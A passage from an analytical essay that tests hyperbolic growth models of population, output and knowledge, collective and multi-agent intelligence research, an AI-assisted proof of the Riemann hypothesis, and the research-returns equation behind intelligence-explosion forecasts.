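Demographers don't expect the acceleration to return. The United Nations (2024) projected a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) that an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056. The economists found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

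### Output and knowledge since the break

Economic output has not kept accelerating, although it could have done so without faster population growth because each person now produces much more. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts growth of 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. Conflict in the Middle East is holding growth down, so 2026 is a poor guide to the trend, but about 3% has been normal for some time.

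At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. In Roodman's equation, one doubling should raise the growth rate by almost half, to about 4.4%. The equation also implies, if we ignore its smaller terms, that

years left until infinity ≈ 1 / (*B* × growth rate)

With his estimate of 0.55 for *B*, growth of 3% a year puts infinity about 61 years away. His median date, 2047, was only 28 years after his last data point in 2019. For the gap to be that short, growth should already have reached about 6.5% a year by 2019, more than twice the actual rate.

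Measures of knowledge grew at an increasing rate at first and then at a roughly constant rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) cites figures that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published in 1963. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, and about every 15 years after that. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years.

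In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) found that the number of US patents also rose very rapidly until about 1860 and then settled into exponential growth. They treat each patent as a combination of existing technologies, which the patent office labels with codes. The number of codes rose linearly until 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes. After the early surge, combining earlier inventions therefore made the number of patents double at roughly constant intervals, with no date at which the curve becomes infinite.

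Journal and patent counts are crude measures of knowledge that treat a great discovery the same as a trivial one. But they don't support the idea that knowledge continued to follow the hyperbola after population no longer did.

### Was there ever one smooth curve?

In 2020, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether growth had accelerated smoothly even before the twentieth century. Much of the historical data is guesswork, including population figures for most of the world as recently as 1500 to 1800. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

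The figures for prehistory are even less reliable. For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used three estimates from a single source published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. A curve that closely fits such numbers may largely reflect the estimators' assumptions.

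Garfinkel also tested how strongly population growth depended on population before 1700. He used the equation

growth rate of *P* = *aP*^*b*

where *P* is population and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0, growth is exponential, and if *b* is 1, it follows Kremer's hyperbola. Garfinkel's range for *b* ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but includes zero. Without the industrial era, then, the population record doesn't clearly show that growth sped up as population rose. He added that the data were too poor for this result to count for much either.

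Garfinkel considers it at least as plausible that growth rose in separate jumps, because different things drove it in different eras. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much property. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. Industrial societies added fossil fuels and organised research. He attributes much of the population surge after 1500 to the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once.

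Christiano objected that growth must have sped up at some point before industrialization. Population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied 13,000-fold by the year 1, but Kremer's growth rates imply only about a 40-fold rise. Christiano acknowledged that an error in the estimate for the year 1 could explain much of the difference. If population had only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation would give about a 100-fold rise, which is far more plausible. The comparison suggests acceleration but doesn't prove it. It also can't show whether the acceleration was smooth, because a single jump when farming spread, around 5000 BC, would produce the same result.

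Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Output reaches infinity in finite time if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the economy's size, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Rejecting an exponent of 1 therefore doesn't rule out other faster-than-exponential curves.

He also objected to judging curves by eye. Any curve fits if we dismiss every gap between it and the data as noise. A proper test checks whether the gaps look random. If a curve levels off in 1950 and the population keeps rising, the later data points all lie above the curve, so it is probably the wrong shape.

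Roodman is right about the exponent, but Garfinkel's range for the centuries before 1700 also includes zero, which would mean no acceleration. Roodman's test gives some support to jumps. After he fitted his model to output up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output would be as high in 1820 as it actually was. He conceded that growth may be best described as episodic, but argued that this wouldn't rule out a singularity because another jump could come, and then a faster one.

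Yakovenko found evidence of both patterns in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). In his analysis, population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then gradually accelerated. Around 1693 it switched to a different curve, and the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. But coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel had pointed out, so it can't explain a change that began so early.

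### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson worked out the alternative in detail by modelling world output over two million years as a series of growth modes. He also included the growth of animal brains, which he thought was the most relevant trend before humans appeared.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
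| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The doubling time for industry is much shorter than the 15 years or so that Hanson observed in the actual economy, because his model treats industry as still taking over. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

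(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A higher value makes the changeover sharper, and a value near zero spreads it over a long period. Hanson's estimate of *a* for the arrival of farming is 2.4. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting quickly. His estimate for industry is only 0.094, perhaps because factories and farms helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

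If the next speed-up matches one of those in the table, the economy will eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

Hanson's curves fit the record better than a single hyperbola. The average error was 1.7% for his three modes and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. However, we would expect his model to fit better because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two.

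We can also check his model against growth since he published it. Industry should have caught up with the older mode in 2020, when the growth rate would be the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year, and it should keep rising after that. Actual growth has been roughly half that rate. The slowdown that counts against Roodman's smooth curve therefore counts against this version of the growth-mode model too.

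### What three transitions can tell us

The forecast of a doubling time in weeks rests on three speed-ups. Only two are transitions within human history, and the third compares the human economy with the size of animal brains. Even if all three came from the same fixed distribution, a fourth would have a 50% chance of falling outside their range. The estimate of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" looks precise because there are so few cases and they happen to be similar.

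The number of transitions also depends on how the modes combine. In another version, Hanson added four exponential curves together, and the average error was almost the same, 1.8%. This version has an extra mode that began to dominate in 1730 and doubled every 58 years, followed by an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years. The next mode's doubling time could then be anything from about 18 days to four years.

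The timing is even less certain. Hanson estimated when the next mode would arrive by assuming the present one would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier one did. In the three-mode version, comparisons with hunting and farming give 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072. The four-curve version gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

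He also tested both versions on data that stopped in 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred three-mode version predicted only 22-fold. It estimated industry's doubling time well, at 6.4 years, but put the date when industry would become dominant around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of speed.

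Past transitions show that the world economy can move to a much higher growth rate, but we can't use them to work out how likely another transition is, because we have no record of other civilisations in which one might have failed to happen.

### Dates that move with the data

The date of a fitted singularity depends heavily on which years the forecaster includes.

| Source | Quantity | Years of data | Date of infinity |
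|---|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | Population | 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 1 to 1958 | 2026.87 |
| Hanson | World output | 2 million BC to 2000 | 2004 |

To illustrate the problem, Bellina and colleagues write that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years in the future, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead. But in the 1960 paper, the 300 and 30 years are margins of error around its 2026 date, not the time left before a singularity.

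Yakovenko's results are a better example of the instability that Bellina and colleagues have in mind. A forecaster in 1700 who had Yakovenko's equation and modern estimates of earlier population would have predicted the year 3130. Three more centuries of data made the predicted date 1,100 years earlier.

Between 1963 and 2026, the predicted date of the singularity moved 140 years later. For a simple hyperbola, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate, which gives a date of 2007 from the 1963 growth rate, 2047 from the 1990 rate and 2147 from the 2026 rate.

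A forecaster can often fit the same data with different singularity dates. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and Yakovenko notes that all three gave reasonable fits, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A steeper curve compensates for a later date. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with a singularity around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

Yakovenko argues that data since 2000 favour 2030, but he reinterprets that year as a population peak instead of the point where population becomes infinite. His revised curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN figure for July 2026 is already 8.30 billion, so the new interpretation didn't make the date any more reliable. He used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but the difference in 2023 was only about 30 million people, too small to explain the gap.

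Bellina and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. In reality, people and inventions arrive one at a time. If we calculate growth in separate steps, the result is finite at every step.

The hyperbola 32/(32 − *t*) reaches infinity in year 32. If we apply the same growth rule in yearly steps, the quantity never becomes infinite, but the steps delay its explosive growth by only a few years. It is about 13 in year 32 and about 17 trillion by year 40.

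### Could AI restart the acceleration?

The 1960 curve can't resume, because its date has passed. By 2020 the world had about 21 billion fewer people than the formula required. But the feedback loop behind the curve could restart if AI systems did the work of the missing people. Money spent on computers would then increase the number of researchers, as extra food once increased the number of people.

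The slowdown since the 1960s is consistent with this explanation. If growth accelerated because ideas led to more people, the acceleration should have ended when ideas stopped having that effect, and it did. But Hanson's account also allows for a long period of steady growth between transitions, so we can't use the slowdown to decide which account is right.

A restart would give a later date than the old one. If Roodman's equation began to hold again in 2026, with growth of 3%, it would reach infinity 61 years later, in 2087. If it began to hold in 2040 with the same growth, the date would be 2101. Both dates assume that the new loop would be as strong as the old one, but the historical value of *B* describes human societies, and there is no strong reason to expect the same value for machines. AI systems can be copied much faster than people can be educated, but they also need chips and electricity,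 which a growing population of farmers didn't.

History suggests that growth can accelerate when the number of people inventing rises with output, but it gives very little support to any particular date for a singularity. We can't estimate how strongly growth would accelerate with AI researchers from population figures, because that depends on how AI research works.

### Data that could settle the question

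Better evidence about early farming societies would help to distinguish a smooth curve from separate jumps. The growth rate should have risen gradually between about 5000 BC and 1500 if there was one smooth curve, but fluctuated around a constant level if farming was a single growth mode. Archaeologists can estimate changes in population from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds in each period, and some studies using this method show separate surges in different regions after intensive farming began. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that such evidence is almost useless for telling the two patterns apart.

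Future growth would be a clearer test. Christiano describes how a new acceleration might first appear if the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two. World output would hardly change while that part was tiny. Once it reached a tenth of the economy, it would add at least five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add ten. Hanson likewise expects a new growth mode to exist on a small scale well before it affects total growth. Economists could therefore look for a sector that keeps doubling this quickly as its share of the economy grows.

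A rise in world growth would at first fit both Roodman's equation and a shift to a new growth mode. With Roodman's exponent, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so a ten-year doubling would lead to one of about seven years and then one of about five. In a new growth mode, doubling times would shrink during the changeover and then settle at a constant length. Telling the two apart might take three doublings or more. If Roodman's equation were right, about two-thirds of the time from the start of the first doubling to the singularity would have passed by the end of the third.

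## Is human collective intelligence a guide to machine intelligence?

More people have often meant faster progress, but population figures don't show why, and the reason matters for AI. If humans outdid other animals mainly because they have better brains, a machine with a much better mind could surpass humans on its own, but if they succeeded mainly by learning from one another, the machine might first need something like a society.

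Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend the social explanation in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They consider the idea of a single mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did, to mean any large jump in what a species or society can do, whether or not it speeds up the next one.

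### A social history of intelligence

They claim that each earlier jump came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. Primates became smarter as their groups grew. Language let each generation start from what the last one had learned, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people who never met coordinate. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes didn't understand how their accounts affected the wider economy.

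Their empirical claim is that AI models now reason socially too. When a model works through a hard problem, its text reads like an argument among several people, and this makes its answers more accurate. They predict that the next jump will come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. Intelligence would then grow "like a city". Heylighen's global brain is an earlier version of this forecast, and Chollet and Hanson also think ability lies more in a civilisation than in any one mind.

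These claims could be true or false separately, since culture might explain the human past even if machine intelligence develops differently. Evans and colleagues forecast where a takeoff would happen, but they give no growth rate or date. Their forecast is therefore compatible with a trillion agents transforming the world in a month or in a century.

The historical argument is weakest at its earliest step. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, so in this case the social change came with better hardware. That link is disputed, because Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The argument fits farming, writing and science much better, because all three appeared within the last 12,000 years, when human brains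 hardly changed.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether the same is true of groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. In the first of their two studies, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. The groups then played draughts against a computer. Their results had a correlation of 0.52 with the factor and 0.18 with the members' average intelligence.

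Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, mostly because women scored higher on the emotion test.

Other psychologists challenged the result. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from Woolley's team and others, and concluded that the common factor explained too little of the performance on most tasks to count as a general ability. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a common factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better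 than the members' skill did.

Organisation probably matters, but psychologists haven't settled how much. The answer bears on AI. If Bates and Gupta are right, the surest way to improve a group is to find better members, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to that of Evans and colleagues. These studies provide no evidence about runaway growth, because the groups met for a few hours and nothing they produced made them better at the next task.

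### Population size and tools

Anthropologists have studied groups that do build on their own results. Kremer used Tasmania as evidence that small, isolated populations invent less. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich tried to explain why the Tasmanians also lost skills they once had, such as making bone tools.

In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few, through luck or a useful mistake, are better. If *N* is the number of learners, *L* is how far a typical copy falls short and *V* is how much the copies vary, then

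change in skill per generation = *V* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *L*

More learners make it more likely that somebody improves on the original. Below a certain population, the losses outweigh the improvements and the skill decays. A skill needs about 600 learners to survive if *L* is seven times *V*, and about 1,700 if *L* is eight times *V*. An island with a thousand learners would therefore keep the easier skill and lose the harder one.

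Henrich's model also casts doubt on dating a singularity from population. Kremer assumed that twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. In Henrich's equation, the gain depends on the logarithm of population, so each doubling adds the same amount to it. If each step up in skill multiplied the number of people the land could feed, population would grow faster than exponentially but would still be finite at every date. Evidence that larger societies have better tools therefore does not support a finite-time singularity.

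Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd collected such evidence in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the types of tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 types of tools, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 types. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many types, which is much closer to Henrich's logarithm than to Kremer's straight proportion. The islands in between vary a good deal. Yap had 43 types with about 4,800 people, and the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with 8,000.

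Ten societies are too few to settle the question, and the cause could run the other way, since better fishing tools feed more people. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that studies of hunter-gatherers mostly find no such link, and that local environmental risks explain their toolkits better. They also doubted that people in traditional societies choose the best teacher from the whole population, as Henrich's model requires, since children often learn from their parents.

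Experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect because the researcher sets the group size. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players learned to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, and could copy one another over 15 rounds. Larger groups were better at preserving the net, and they improved their tools more often.

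Too much contact can also hinder discovery. In a later experiment, Derex and Boyd (2016) found that groups of six discovered more when they worked in smaller subgroups that occasionally exchanged members. When all six could see all of one another's work, they soon copied the same solution and stopped exploring. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) found that people who built paper aeroplanes improved on earlier designs when they learned from one or two predecessors, but not when they learned from four. A larger population seems to help only if its members copy accurately and don't all copy the same thing.

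### Cities and another finite-time singularity

The comparison of intelligence to a city has some mathematics behind it. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues, in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), compared cities of different sizes using the equation

*Y* = *kN*^*p*

where *N* is a city's population, *Y* is something the city has or produces, and *k* and *p* are constants. If *p* is above 1, larger cities have more of it per person.

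| Quantity | Exponent *p* | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crime (US) | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Electrical cable (Germany) | 0.87 | 9% less |
| Petrol stations (US) | 0.77 | 15% less |

They explained the high exponents by the number of contacts between people, which rises faster than population. They then supposed that a city spends its output on upkeep and growth:

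d*N*/d*t* = *uN*^*p* − *mN*

The constant *u* measures how much growth the output can support, and *m* measures the resources needed for upkeep. If *p* is above 1 and output exceeds upkeep, the population reaches infinity on a finite date. Bettencourt and colleagues take this to mean that the city will run short of resources and stagnate or collapse unless a major innovation restarts growth under new conditions. In their account, the city is larger after each restart and reaches the next crisis sooner, so innovations must come ever faster.

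With an exponent close to 1, this acceleration is very weak. If *p* is 1.15 and upkeep is small, a city growing by 2% a year is more than 300 years from its singularity. The time between crises halves only when the population is about a hundred times larger. Roodman's estimate for world output corresponds to an exponent of 1.55, so the city data support a singularity this century much less than his data do.

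The exponents are also in doubt. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) drew city boundaries in England and Wales in many different ways and found that most quantities rose in proportion to population. Cosma Shalizi (2011) found that the mix of industries in US cities explained differences in output per person better than size did. Ambitious graduates also move to big cities, which makes those cities more productive without making the country more productive.

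The data also compare different cities at one time, while the growth equation describes one city over many years. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy (2018) tested whether the first can predict the second, using traffic delays in 101 US cities. As individual cities grew, their delays didn't follow the exponent from the comparison between cities. The singularity depends on the same inference from many cities to one, so the scaling data don't establish it.

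### Arguments inside a single model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas base their claim about AI on a study they co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and to related models not trained to reason this way. They then used another AI system to identify signs of conversation in the text, such as a question followed by an answer, or a conflict between viewpoints. After adjusting for the length of the text, they found that DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions 35 percentage points more often than its counterpart, and changed viewpoint 21 points more often.

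To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers used a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and varied its strength while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening it lowered accuracy from 27.1% to 23.8%.

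They also trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its output began to include self-questioning and contrasts between approaches, although neither was rewarded. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 rounds of training, the dialogue group was right 38% of the time and the monologue group 28%. In another model family, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 rounds.

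These experiments are good evidence that small models solve arithmetic puzzles better when they stop and challenge themselves, but it is less clear that this makes them societies. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found a similar change in seven model families. Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for the others. But self-correction could also be a single reasoner checking its own work, as a person does when solving a crossword alone.

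Kim, Lai and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of leading models, because the causal experiments used small models and the results for the large ones are correlations.

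Even if the social interpretation is right, it isn't evidence against a sharp takeoff inside one system, because a model that can simulate a useful debate on its own has some of the benefits of a group.

### When a team of agents beats one

If the social theory of intelligence carries over to machines, AI agents should often do better in teams. Human groups sometimes do much better than people working alone. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that required choosing which cards to turn over. Only 9% of the students who worked alone chose correctly, compared with 75% of the groups.

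AI teams have a much more mixed record. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. Teams ranged from 81% better than a single agent to 70% worse. They did best at financial analysis, where a coordinator could give different parts of the question to different agents. They did worst at planning in a game, where each step depended on earlier ones and every team design did at least 39% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

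Many earlier successes for teams of models came from comparing a team with a single quick answer. A fairer comparison gives one model the same computing power to answer repeatedly and takes its most common answer. If questions and answers are about equally long, five agents that debate for two rounds process as much text as 20 separate attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored about four percentage points lower on average than single models that could make repeated attempts or had a similar budget.

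One of those studies shows that a debate can beat a single answer even when the discussion makes the results worse. A single answer was right 67% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a vote on the five agents' first answers, given before any of them had read the others', was right 74.7% of the time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model of conformity to show how this can happen. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 75%, so debate raises it if it starts below that level and lowers it if it starts above.

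Conformity also means that a large team may contain very little variety. The French engineer Max Ringelmann showed over a century ago that people each pull a rope less hard in a group than alone. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated how many independent agents an AI team is equivalent to. After a debate, five copies of a reasoning model were equivalent to 1.02 independent agents. A weaker model without such reasoning did slightly better, at 1.12.

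Agreement among agents is poor evidence that they are right. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes groups of models that worked on a card puzzle. When the researchers disguised the puzzle so that the models couldn't rely on a familiar solution, the models still agreed almost completely, but mostly on wrong answers.

Agents can help one another more when they know different things. Suppose each of three agents holds a card marked 0 or 1, and they need to know whether the total is odd. One agent, or any two who compare cards, can only guess, but all three together can be certain. Copies of a model that have read the same question have no comparable information to share.

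Teams can also help when a task is too long for one agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams at linking several facts when both did the same amount of reasoning. But they expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of all the material in its context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. An agent working alone that made one mistake in every 10,000 steps would have almost no chance of doing this.

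Evans and colleagues could reply that these teams are primitive. Effective human organisations have hierarchies, specialists and rules for disagreement, and AI developers have used very little of what social scientists know about them. That is a reasonable defence, but so far adding agents has not reliably made AI teams more intelligent, and the defence makes their forecast depend on a kind of organisation that nobody has yet shown to work.

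### Culture and the gap between apes and humans

Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap between apes and humans to better brain design. The cultural explanation is that a modest change made people better at learning from one another, and accumulated knowledge produced most of the remaining gap. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better at copying solutions, communicating and understanding what someone else was trying to do.

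The timing also suggests that brains alone didn't produce civilisation. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If culture explains most of humanity's advance, an AI with a slightly better design than its predecessors shouldn't suddenly surpass civilisation. It would have to build up new knowledge step by step. Language models have already learned from human writing, so they have had much of the benefit that culture gave our ancestors and can't get it again.

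However, a cultural explanation can also include a sudden change. In Henrich's equation, skills decay as long as the losses from copying exceed the gains. A slight improvement in copying, or a few more learners, can turn this slow decay into steady accumulation. Fermi's reactor had a similar threshold, where a tiny increase in *k* started a chain reaction.

AI systems could also accumulate knowledge much faster than people. Trained models can be copied exactly, so *L* in Henrich's equation falls to zero, and even a single learner loses nothing. If machines completed a round of learning every week, they would complete about 1,300 in a 25-year human generation. Evans and colleagues describe agents that already split into copies, divide a task and recombine the results. These abilities could make a collective takeoff sharp.

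But progress in the equation also depends on *V*, the variation among learners, and exact copying adds none. If every copy has the same idea, a million copies achieve little more than one. A sharp collective takeoff would require copies that try different things and a reliable way to recognise the best result. That is easy when a computer can check a proof or time a program, but much harder when the agents can only persuade one another.

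The contrast between one mind and a society is also less clear for machines than for people. If a company ran a million copies of one model in one data centre, Yudkowsky could call them one system and Evans could call them a society. They would disagree about what to do. Evans and colleagues worry that fear of a single superintelligence will lead governments to guard against a machine that may never exist. They would rather build institutions in which AI systems and people check one another, much as courts and auditors do now. But human societies took centuries to develop such institutions, and people might not have that long if a society of machines grew quickly.

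### One mathematician, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a useful test of these ideas, because a whole community had failed to solve the problem. Few people expected a solution so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining Millennium problems, which included this one, by the end of 2026.

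Levent Alpöge and Claude put the main ideas together in about six weeks. Alpöge says he guided the work by analogy with an older proof of a related result, while Claude supplied much of the technical work in areas he didn't know well. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude had earlier spent a day and a half coordinating a team of about 60 subagents on the problem and improved a bound related to the hypothesis. That attempt didn't settle the hypothesis, but Anthropic presented it as a sign that AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

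The proof supports Evans and colleagues in several ways. A person and an AI found it together, using mathematics that many others had developed. Its 17 million lines of code directly require only Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics. The community established within a day that the proof was correct. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and several independently written programs checked the result (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length.

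But the community's size mattered less than its accumulated knowledge. In Kremer's data, the number of inventors and the stock of technology rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. Claude, by contrast, had learned from the work of generations of mathematicians but needed only one mathematician to help it go further. If AI research can work the same way, progress could depend much less on the number of people than it has in the past.

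*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI systems. It relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. Human mathematicians may need years to understand the argument well enough to build on it, but an AI system could start from the checked code immediately.

The case is weaker evidence that only a human and an AI together could have succeeded. Williams reports that mathematicians were still examining a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Small groups also made major discoveries long before AI. In a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and Evans himself found that small teams were more likely to disrupt a field, while large ones more often developed existing ideas. Andrew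 Wiles worked mostly alone on Fermat's Last Theorem, though he relied on what others had proved. But Wiles had to master the mathematics in his proof before he could finish it, whereas Alpöge released a complete proof while still learning much of the mathematics behind it.

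## Does progress in AI outrun the growing difficulty of research?

An improvement in AI software can make the next AI better at the same kind of research, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't do by itself. Progress may still slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Most of the recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation from economics to compare these two effects.

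### The research equation

In this equation, *A* is the quality of AI software, which can be measured by how much computing a given result takes. If a new method lets developers train an equally good model with half the computing, *A* doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. By 2026, better methods had cut the computing needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text to 1/700 of its 2019 level, so *A* rose 700-fold by this measure.

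Progress depends on research effort, *E*, which we can think of as the number of researchers. Doubling their number usually less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The equation therefore raises *E* to a power, λ. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

Progress also depends on how much researchers have already found. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Leaving out a constant that sets the overall pace, the equation is

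d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

Like Bostrom's formula, this divides effort by difficulty, but it is more exact. If β is 0, the same researchers can improve software by the same percentage every year indefinitely. Korotayev's equations for population and technology assume this, with λ equal to 1. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

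For growth to stay steady, effort must rise fast enough to cancel out the growing difficulty. Each doubling of effort then supports λ/β doublings of software quality, a ratio called the returns ratio, *r*.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that needs half as much computing can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. The equation becomes

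d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality now doubles the research effort. If *r* is above 1, the added effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of research, so each doubling comes sooner than the last and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. If *r* is exactly 1, *A* grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The letter *r* can cause confusion because the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the returns ratio. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, the returns ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

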